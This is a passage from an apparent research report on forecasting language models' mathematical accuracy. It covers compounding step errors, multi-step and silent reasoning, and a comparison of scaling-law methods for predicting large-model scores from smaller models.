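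A measure found in one model might still be useful for another. Huang and colleagues identified the circular patterns for modular addition in models that had learned the task, then looked for the same kind of pattern in other models and at earlier stages of training. Models with more of these patterns generally had higher accuracy on unseen pairs. The researchers did not test whether the patterns could predict a later rise in accuracy.

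The amount of warning may also vary between skills. Baherwani and colleagues found that the attention patterns appeared in the same short interval as the skill itself, so monitoring them would have given almost no warning. Liu and colleagues' study of learning order used similarities between tasks inside a model to predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But measuring those similarities required examples that the model had already answered correctly, so the method doesn't work for a skill the model entirely lacks.

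Internal measurements are therefore most promising for predicting whether a new model is about to learn a skill that some other model has already learned, such as long addition. For a skill that no model has yet shown, researchers would have to guess what mechanism to look for.

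## Why does multi-step reasoning arrive later than its single steps?

A model that gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time will get only about 60% of ten-step calculations entirely right, because the probabilities multiply, as they do for the tokens of a long answer under exact-match scoring. To get 95% of ten-step calculations right, the model needs about 99.5% accuracy on each step. On the invented accuracy curve used earlier, going from 95% to 99.5% takes about 15 times as much compute, or nearly two years of progress if training compute grows fourfold a year.

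### How far a model gets before its first mistake

The calculation also works in reverse. If p is the accuracy per step and s is the success rate we want, the number of steps H satisfies p^H = s, so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

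At high accuracy, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that scores on short problems can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially. Each doubling in length needs a smaller gain in accuracy per step than the one before. To finish a one-step task half the time, a model needs 50% accuracy per step, and for tasks of two, four, eight, 16 and 32 steps it needs 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

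In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to reach the opposite conclusion, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Any fixed error rate will spoil a long enough answer. The disagreement is more about whether the error rate will keep falling than about the formula.

The formula also shows why short tests are poor at forecasting long derivations. A model with 99.9% accuracy has a 50% length of 693 steps and makes one mistake on average in a test of 1,000 single steps. It has a 37% chance of making none, in which case the estimated 50% length would be infinite, and an 8% chance of making three or more, in which case the estimate would be about 230 steps or fewer.

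### Following a plan

A model can fail at a long problem because it chose the wrong steps or because it made mistakes carrying out the right ones. To isolate the second kind of failure, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after both is 57.

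In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to look up numbers and add them to a running total without writing out any working. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by step 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce that result. The first step is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, so there is nothing to add. But the models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They had more trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

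Larger models lasted more turns, although the task requires no knowledge beyond the prompt. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because neither model family had more than four sizes.

When they then corrected every answer in the record of earlier turns, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers instead, the models made more mistakes at turn 100, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. Larger models were no less prone to this. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes will probably contain more.

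This effect can't explain why runs failed within 15 turns, because a run failed at its first mistake, and until then the model had no mistakes of its own to imitate. The effect matters more for whether a model can recover from a mistake.

Thinking before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned first were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their training had rewarded correct answers, which may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Telling models to check the previous total was less effective, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

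In a final test, the models received many words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, no model managed more than six words, including one with about a trillion parameters. With it, the leading models did far better:

| Model | Longest list | Accuracy per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
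| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini's, but their implied per-step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The exact lengths are uncertain because each leading model had only 20 to 50 runs.

Majority voting helped much less here than it had helped Minerva on MATH. When Gemma 3 generated many direct answers, using as many tokens in total as it would have used for written working, the most common answer was only slightly more accurate than a single direct answer.

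### When mistakes are not independent

The formula assumes that every step is equally difficult, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. A short derivation shows how much this matters. To integrate x cos 2x by parts, a model has to:

1. Choose u = x and dv = cos 2x dx.
2. Find du = dx and v = ½ sin 2x.
3. Substitute these into uv − ∫v du to get ½x sin 2x − ∫½ sin 2x dx.
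4. Work out the remaining integral to get ½x sin 2x + ¼ cos 2x + C.

Suppose a model gets 90% of such steps right on average. Its success rate on this derivation, and on one ten times as long, depends on how the mistakes occur:

| Pattern of mistakes | Four steps | Forty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and never corrected | 66% | 1.5% |
| Independent, with a 50% chance at each later step of correcting an earlier mistake | 84% | 83% |
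| One step in every four is hard (60% accuracy), and the rest are always right | 60% | 0.6% |
| All in the same tenth of derivations | 90% | 90% |

Correcting mistakes changes the shape of the curve the most. A model could differentiate its answer, see that the result is not x cos 2x, and look for the mistake. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and c is the chance of correcting an earlier one, the success rate settles at c / (c + ε) instead of falling to zero. Here c is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, so it settles at about 83%.

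If the mistakes occur mainly on hard steps, the total number of steps matters less than the number of hard ones. A forty-step derivation with only one hard step would still succeed 60% of the time. The last row describes a model that either has learned the method or hasn't, so a long derivation is no harder for it than a short one.

A forecaster who knew only that the model gets 90% of steps right could therefore predict anything from 0.6% to 90% accuracy on the long derivation. Testing the model on derivations of several lengths would show which pattern fits best.

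### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Dziri's team represented long multiplication as a graph, where each intermediate result is a point with arrows leading to it from the numbers used to calculate it. For 7 × 49, the steps are to multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6, multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and write the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The length of the longest chain of arrows measures how many steps must happen in order.

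GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). The number of single-digit products rises from nine to 16, so if each had the same independent chance of error, accuracy should have fallen only to about 39%. The longer multiplications must have been harder in some other way, perhaps because they needed more intermediate results at once or were rarer in the training text.

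Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, with sizes up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes, but got only 2% right when one number had four digits and the other three. Training on written steps did not help it with larger problems. The researchers also continued training long after scores had stopped improving, hoping to see grokking, the delayed generalisation that occurs in modular addition, but this did not help with larger problems either. The extended training cost about $50,000 for the version without written steps.

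The researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar pieces of calculations instead of applying a general method. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong ones. When GPT-3 wrote out its steps for four-digit by two-digit problems, a size left out of its training on written steps, 82.3% of its correct answers came after steps that contained a mistake, so the final answers can't all have come from the written steps. The frequency evidence is weaker, since common calculations may also be easier for other reasons.

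Dziri and colleagues also argued that instructing a model to work step by step could not solve the problem, and that the model's chance of failure would approach 100% as tasks grew larger. They themselves derived the limit c / (c + ε) as an upper bound on success, but they assumed that a model would recover from a mistake only by luck, which makes c tiny.

Later models contradicted the practical part of this prediction. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, found that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while o1, an early reasoning model, had trouble mainly beyond nine digits. In the 2025 tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 reliably multiplied even longer numbers when it reasoned at length. Models can evidently solve much longer problems step by step if they make few enough mistakes or correct enough of them.

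The claim about familiar patterns is harder to settle, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data and GPT-5 may have trained on products of long numbers. But a model can succeed on longer numbers than it trained on. Quanta Magazine describes a model from the University of Maryland that trained on additions of up to 20 digits and then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. The researchers had given it extra information about each digit's position, and without that information accuracy was about 3%.

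### Combining more skills with scale

A long derivation also needs several different skills, such as differentiating, factorising and keeping track of signs. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that the number of skills a model can combine should double with each tenfold increase in model size and training data. Their argument starts from the excess loss, which is the part of the loss above the minimum that even an ideal predictor would have:

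1. Assume that understanding a passage of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list.
2. Assume that the model's mistakes on simple questions about the passages are proportional to its excess loss. Call the share of passages it misunderstands θ.
3. Join the passages in pairs. A pair contains a misunderstanding if either passage does, so the share of faulty pairs is at most 2θ.
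4. Under the Chinchilla law, ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the excess loss. The share of faulty pairs then falls back to θ.
5. Each pair of passages draws on twice as many random skills, which can be grouped into random pairs of skills. The model should therefore be at least as good at pairs of skills as it previously was at single ones.

Another tenfold increase would make the model competent at groups of four skills, and a third would extend this to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills, there are far more possible groups of eight than tokens in any training set, so the model would be competent at combinations it had never seen.

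Ten times the parameters and ten times the data take 100 times the compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows 100-fold about every 3.3 years, and the number of skills would double in that time. Arora and Goyal present this as a lower limit because their theory ignores anything a particular network design might add.

The assumptions fit mathematics poorly. The skills in a derivation are not a random mixture, because integration by parts nearly always also needs algebra. The theory concerns average understanding of passages like those in the training text, not whether a model can carry out a sequence of steps without error. Arora and Goyal also acknowledge that the theory can't predict how fast the loss will fall on specialised text such as mathematics, which a forecaster would need to know.

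Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the general idea in *Skill-Mix* by asking models to combine several skills, picked at random from a list of 101, in a few sentences on a random topic. One task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Most models already failed with three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination of skills and topic that was absent from its training text.

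Larger models generally managed more skills, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so its score can't confirm the rate of doubling. The test also measures short pieces of writing, in which a clumsy metaphor doesn't affect whether the next sentence is right, as an early mistake in a derivation usually would.

### Reasoning without written steps

Multi-step problems are much harder when a model has to answer immediately. Researchers often study this with two-step questions, such as "When was Frédéric Chopin's father born?" The model has to identify the father as Nicolas Chopin and then recall his birth date, 15 April 1771, without writing down the name first.

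*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested one-step and two-step questions on models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. When the models needed only one fact to give a person's birth year, they were right at least 99% of the time. When they had to go through another person first, only the 8-billion-parameter models reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Two independent steps at 99% would give 98%, so compounding errors explain almost none of this failure. The models could recall the facts but had barely begun to learn how to combine them without writing out the intermediate steps.

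*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but only with a lot of training data. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) proposes a scaling law that predicts the smallest model that can do this from the complexity of the data.

The number of layers matters too, because each layer can use the results of the one before it. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. If A and B are facts, "A and B imply C" and "C implies D" together prove D in two steps. The training problems needed up to six steps. With enough layers, and training designed to discourage shortcuts, models that answered immediately were nearly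 as accurate as models that wrote out the proof. Models still needed to write out the proof for problems of up to 12 steps.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which puts a firm limit on how much it can compute without writing readable intermediate steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest sequence of operations a model can perform without them, and calculates upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. These bounds can rule out some long calculations, but a model may not have learned to use all the depth it has.

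Recent models seem to make more use of the computation that extra tokens provide, even when those tokens contain no reasoning. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots before the answer did not improve accuracy. But *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that meaningless text, such as counting up from one, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer immediately.

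Silent reasoning is still improving more slowly than written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates how quickly the length that models can handle is growing. An earlier study found that this length doubled every 182 days for models that write out their reasoning on software tasks. Redwood Research found that doubling took about twice as long for models that answer immediately. Over three years, the length would grow about 64-fold at the first rate and about eightfold at the second. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But the rates were similar until GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since then to written reasoning, so a forecast that extended the trend in immediate answers would have missed most of that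 progress.

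## Can small models predict a large model's mathematical accuracy?

Before paying for a large training run, developers usually want to predict its result from smaller models trained in the same way. This is less ambitious than the worst forecasts of mathematical ability, which extrapolated from a handful of scores over many orders of magnitude. Researchers check predictions from smaller models with back-tests, in which they fit a curve to those models' scores and compare its predictions with the known scores of larger models. In one back-test on GSM8K, the average error was 5.6 percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times as much training compute.

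### Predicting GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's performance before it had finished training the model. The test was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python programs and a computer checks whether they work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted the formula

average of −ln(pass rate) = A / C^α

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants.

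Averaging the logarithms gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model passes one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, its ordinary average is 26%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. A problem that a small model never solves makes the average infinite. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

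The forecast therefore covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, and it applied to groups of problems rather than single ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, note that performance on one problem can get worse as models grow even while the average improves smoothly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that OpenAI did not disclose the full method, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast. OpenAI did not publish a similar forecast for mathematics.

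### Measuring tiny success rates

Instead of leaving out the hardest problems, a forecaster can let small models try them until they succeed, as Hu and colleagues did. To the resulting success rates they fitted a curve of the same form as OpenAI's, with the number of parameters N in place of compute:

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

The formula comes from multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, as Schaeffer and colleagues did to explain apparent jumps.

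The very accurate prediction for the coding test came from fitting a separate curve to each problem and averaging the results. A single curve through the average success rate predicted 6.55%, when the actual rate was 5.99%. Separate curves can help because easy problems approach 100% while hard ones have barely begun to improve, and a single curve hides that difference. On the emoji puzzles, however, the single curve came closer to the actual rate.

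Hu and colleagues also proved that if a problem has several independent steps and the success rate on each step follows the formula, the success rate on the whole problem improves more slowly than the formula predicts. This is because the easy steps soon stop mattering and the hardest ones limit the model's success. A forecaster who fits the formula to small models will therefore be too optimistic about how well the large one handles long derivations.

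Other tasks had the opposite problem. On at least five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual rules from examples, success rates accelerated relative to the formula. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several ways of solving a problem, and that a better one takes over as the network grows. A curve based on that idea fitted the results well, but they did not use it to predict a larger model's performance. Such a prediction would require knowing in advance that a better method was about to take over.

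### Going through the loss

Many developers split the prediction into two stages. Meta used this approach for Llama 3, and Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, developed it using a "ladder" of small models trained for the purpose. The method works as follows:

1. For each small model, measure the task loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
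2. Fit a power law to the task losses and use it to predict the large model's task loss, L.
3. Convert L into accuracy with a sigmoid, such as b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. The task loss can fall steadily while accuracy is close to chance, so the first stage can use smaller models than a direct fit to accuracy could.

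The second stage can magnify errors from the first. On a hypothetical test with four options, b is 25% and a is 75%. If k is 5, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost five points near the middle of the curve, but hardly at all near either end.

Meta reported that its forecast for the largest Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low, although it extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute. Meta fitted the sigmoid partly to the earlier Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the small models used in the first stage, so it did not have to infer the upper part of the curve from the small models alone.

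Both Meta and Bhagia's team used multiple-choice questions. As Krajewski and colleagues point out, it isn't obvious which loss to use when the model writes its own answer. A GSM8K problem can have many correct solutions, so a model that gives a low probability to the official one may still have a good chance of reaching the right answer another way.

### When the trend changes direction

A single power law can't describe a skill that improves slowly up to some point and then much faster. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws together. With one change of direction, or break, their formula is

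y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the score or error, x is the quantity being increased, and a is the limit that y approaches. If a is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the graph is nearly a straight line with slope −c₀ until x gets close to d. It then bends and continues with slope −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how sharp the bend is. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

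Of 20 language tasks, this formula extrapolated most accurately on 75%, and the best of four simpler formulas did so on 10%. Half of the tasks were BIG-bench tests, and the rest measured loss in language modelling or translation. A formula with so many constants can fit almost any smooth curve, so the important evidence is how well it predicts points the researchers left out of the fit.

Caballero and colleagues tested a scaling formula on four-digit addition, using a one-layer network and training sets of 144 to 1,008 problems. They averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The trend became steeper at around 415 problems, but the formula accurately predicted results for larger training sets only when the fit included sets of at least 720. The largest set had 1,008 problems, so the successful extrapolation covered at most a 1.4-fold increase in training data.

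More runs would have helped only up to a point. In a simulation without random variation, the fit still needed results from training sets of at least 415 problems, the size at which the break occurred. Caballero and colleagues conclude that results from before a sharp break may contain too little information to predict what comes after it, however precisely researchers measure them. They also tried to predict the scores of one size of GPT-3 from those of the other seven. This worked on some language tests, but on many others the scores varied too much for seven data points to be enough.

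### Bringing the jump forward

If small models haven't reached a break, extra training may help them reach it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this idea to predict when models given only a few examples would start to beat guessing. They wanted to find this threshold in advance, whereas Du's team had located one for GSM8K by training models that crossed it.

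Their method had four steps:

1. Take copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of GSM8K's training data, often only a few hundred problems at the low end.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss on general text at which accuracy starts to rise. The more problems a model is fine-tuned on, the earlier this happens, and so the higher the loss.
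4. Fit a curve to these thresholds and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

For the third step, they modeled accuracy as A × max(E − L, 0) + B, which stays at B until the loss L falls below the threshold E, then rises linearly as L falls further. For the fourth, they modeled the threshold as E = k(ln n)^α + c, where n is the number of fine-tuning examples. In practice, they fitted the two formulas together.

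The predictions were compared with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On GSM8K and three other tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true value. Removing the later copies of the small model showed how early a prediction could succeed. The lead was 3.9 times the compute on GSM8K, 4.3 times on MMLU, and about twice on the other two tests. If training compute grows fourfold each year, the GSM8K lead is about a year.

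A prediction could count as successful even if its error in compute was about as large as that lead. Under the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times the compute, though the scale differs for other training text. The GSM8K result was also noisy. One prediction used more data than the earliest successful one but fell just outside the limit. Three copies of the small model had already passed the threshold, although they scored under 3%, barely above the 2.6% from always giving the most common answer.

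Snell and colleagues also estimated that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, to begin solving APPS, a difficult programming test. Nobody has been able to check this prediction because Meta's largest Llama 2 had 70 billion. The method predicts when a score will start to rise, not when it will reach 95%. They contrast its fourfold lead with OpenAI's thousandfold lead, which was possible because the small models could already solve some of the problems.

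### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski's team, at Apple, dropped the intermediate loss and fitted accuracy against compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

This formula resembles OpenAI's, but it uses accuracy on the whole test instead of averaging the logarithms of accuracy on separate problems. For multiple-choice tests, the score was first rescaled so that random guessing counted as zero.

To see the shape of the curve, suppose a model scores 10% and one with ten times the compute scores 30%. The quantity −ln(accuracy) falls from 2.30 to 1.20, a drop of 48%. If every further tenfold increase in compute lowers it by the same proportion, the next scores are 53%, 72%, 84%, 91% and 95%. A straight line through the first two scores would give 50%, 70%, 90% and then 110%, which is impossible.

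Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. They fitted a curve to the models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. The actual GSM8K scores were around 58%, so the error was about a tenth of the score.

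A broken power law had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, and was off by 8.1 points on GSM8K. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve tests, so the evidence for the simpler one is modest. In a separate comparison, the two-stage method did much worse than the direct fit, with average errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points compared with 1.5. It sometimes fit the small models more closely but still predicted the large ones less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted accuracy. They built the two-stage version themselves, so a team that specialised in the method might have got better results.

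On the hypothetical curve above, an error of a few points matters more near the top, where the curve is much flatter. At 58% accuracy, an error of 5.6 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.9 in compute, or five to six months if compute grows fourfold a year. Predicting 93% instead of 95% is an error of only two points but corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in compute. A method can therefore predict scores well and still be poor at predicting when a model will become reliable.

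The formula also assumes that enough compute will bring accuracy to 100%. The true limit is lower if a test's answer key contains errors, so the team offers a version with an adjustable maximum. Another extension has separate terms for model size (N) and training data (D), −ln(accuracy) = A / N^α + B / D^β, to cover models trained on different numbers of tokens per parameter. Its average error on held-out models was 1.8 points.

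The results apply only to one way of training. When the researchers trained similar models on web text alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on mathematics and code were no better than chance, which left no mathematical trend to extend. The researchers also excluded every result less than five points above chance from the fits, because low scores were too noisy, so the direct method can't predict when a skill will first appear.

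### Predicting the rest of a training run

Developers can also predict a large model's accuracy from the early part of its own training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs tested on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts a range of likely accuracies at a later point from the accuracies measured so far, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

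NeuNeu predicted the rest of each new run from the first 20%, so its forecasts extended to at most five times the compute already used. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids that converted loss into accuracy, even though the researchers gave the sigmoids the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu's 80% ranges contained the result 77.6% of the time, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

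NeuNeu also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. Its training runs had at most a billion parameters, but it was still more accurate than the formulas on models with up to 12 billion. The sigmoids' errors were around four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. Part of NeuNeu's advantage came from using separate token probabilities, which can distinguish models that have the same average loss, for instance when one is better at common words and the other at technical terms.

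Patel and colleagues used information closer to the task, the models' predictions of the tokens in expert solutions. They combined ten measurements of these predictions with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 scores. Some weightings emphasise rare tokens, and others those where the model's predictions are uncertain. They tested forecasts on a single 7-billion-parameter model by fitting curves to its first 80,000 training steps and predicting its accuracy after 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute.

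All ten tests in that experiment were multiple choice, and none required long mathematical reasoning. The mathematical evidence comes from a separate experiment that ranked 18 finished reasoning models. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 for both the AIME and HMMT competitions. When the predictions were based on loss on web text, the correlations were 0.37 for AIME and 0.25 for HMMT. A ranking can help a developer choose between models, but it does not predict their scores.

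The same approach may reduce the compute needed to choose training text. With models of up to 90 million parameters, a score based on expert solutions ranked 25 collections of text as accurately as ordinary test scores did, using about a ten-thousandth of the compute. These tests were also multiple choice, so it isn't known whether the method could have predicted the benefit of technical text for competition algebra.

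### Combining models from different developers

Outside forecasters usually can't train a series of models, so they have to compare published scores from models that differ in training text, design and prompting as well as size. Epoch AI did this in 2023 with 36 models from 11 families, covering five orders of magnitude in compute. It used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameter count and training tokens, then converted that loss into the compute an optimally trained model would need to reach it. This made it possible to compare models with different balances of size and data.

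Predictions of scores averaged over many tasks were off by about 6 points one order of magnitude ahead, and the error grew for predictions further ahead. Predictions for single tasks were less reliable. More than half had an error below 10%, but a few were far worse, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Single-task predictions were still more accurate than simply using the task's average score. Epoch AI also estimated that models would reach 80% on BIG-bench, roughly human level, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% chance that 5 × 10^26 would be enough.

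Like Finnveden's curves, these fits assume that two models with the same estimated loss are equally capable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) relaxes this assumption using about 100 public models. It replaces each model's benchmark scores with a few underlying measures of capability. Model families may need different amounts of compute to reach a given capability, but the relationship between capability and performance on a new task is the same for all of them and usually follows a sigmoid.

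Ruan found that small models could predict several supposedly emergent abilities in this way, and that results on simpler tests could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. The method can also forecast how much chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting will help as models improve. The early forecasts for MATH lacked this information. However, the method needs results from models already tested with a technique, so it would not have predicted the technique's invention.

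Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Cotra extended by a year to forecast FrontierMath scores for 2026, also combines results from many benchmarks. Its annual trend reflects better training methods and data as well as more compute, so it can help predict when models will reach a given score, but a developer can't use it to predict what a planned model with a given amount of compute will score.

For mathematics specifically, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, added the length of the prompt to the calculation:

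accuracy = [1 − e^(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − e^(−B(n/n₀)^β)]

C is training compute and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. Another term lowers the prediction to almost zero if the prompt is longer than the model can handle. The two brackets are multiplied, so more solved examples can't make up for a severe lack of training, or the reverse.

The researchers fitted the formula to twelve versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using 3,550 problems from GSM8K, MATH, DeepMind Mathematics and a set of algebra word problems. The prompts contained up to 511 solved examples. The average error was 1 point on the models used in the fit. On five others, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, it ranged from 0.2 to 6.9 points. The largest of these had 13 times the compute of any model in the fit.

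These small errors are less impressive than they look because the scores were also low. For the smallest Google model, the first bracket is only about 10%, so the formula can't predict an accuracy above that. The actual score was 6.6 points higher than the prediction, or at least 60% higher in relative terms. The result also pools arithmetic, word problems and competition questions, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

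### How often do the trends hold?

Most of these studies report successes on tasks the researchers chose. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks in an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which proposed a simple curve relating loss to performance. Only 18 of them (39%) followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much from model to model, or showed no trend.

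Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. Gadre's team trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and tested them on CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the same models and scores made C4 training seem to bring earlier improvement when loss was measured on computer code.

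Trends also differed between studies. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another team's, which used more answer options per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's results showed a trend but the other team's had no visible one. Lourie and colleagues attributed the BoolQ difference to the other team's narrower range of models, whose losses were too close together for the trend to stand out.

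The 39% figure counts only tasks that closely fit one simple type of curve, so the remaining tasks may still be predictable. A broken power law or a sigmoid could describe some of the sudden jumps, although a forecaster would still need results from after the jump begins. The BoolQ example suggests that a wider range of models would reveal some of the missing trends. Lourie and colleagues also reused data from just two projects, and they accept that better techniques may make such predictions more reliable. Lourie and two of those colleagues, Hu and Cho, later worked on NeuNeu, partly because no single formula seemed to suit every task.

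Much of the disagreement comes from which results each study counts. OpenAI left out the hardest problems, Krajewski's team left out scores near chance, and Epoch AI found that its method needed models that had already made some progress. Lourie and colleagues kept every task. Averages are also easier to predict than single tasks because some of the errors cancel. Gadre's team found a regular trend in the average over many tasks, though most individual tasks did not follow one.

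A large model's score is therefore usually predictable to within a few points over a severalfold increase in compute, if small models already solve some problems of the same type and the developer trains the large model in the same way. OpenAI and Meta made accurate forecasts over much larger increases, but only for one coding test and one set of science questions, respectively. The evidence for mathematics comes mostly from GSM8K, where forecast errors were larger than on other tests. None of these studies separately back-tested a forecast for trigonometry or calculus.

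The errors in the table are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tests and measured error in different ways.

| Method | Information needed | Range tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log pass rate | Similar smaller models that sometimes solve each problem | 1,000 times the compute | Small on most groups of coding problems |
| Repeated sampling | Up to 100,000 attempts per problem | 1.6 times the parameters | From under 0.1% to 19% of the true success rate |
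| Two stages, through task loss | Probabilities of the correct answers | 6.7 times the compute; about 10,000 times for Llama 3 | 4.4 to 4.7 points in the shorter test; slightly too low for Llama 3 |
| Broken power law | Results from beyond the break | 6.7 times the compute | 2.5 points; 8.1 on GSM8K |
| Fine-tuning small models | Saved copies of a small model and training problems | 3.9 times the compute on GSM8K | Threshold within 0.1 in loss, with one failure |
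| Direct power law | Similar smaller models scoring above chance | 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points; 5.6 on GSM8K |
| NeuNeu | First 20% of the run, plus many past runs | 5 times the compute | 2.0 points |
| Scores on expert solutions | Expert solutions and the early part of the run | 18 times the compute | 2.4 points |
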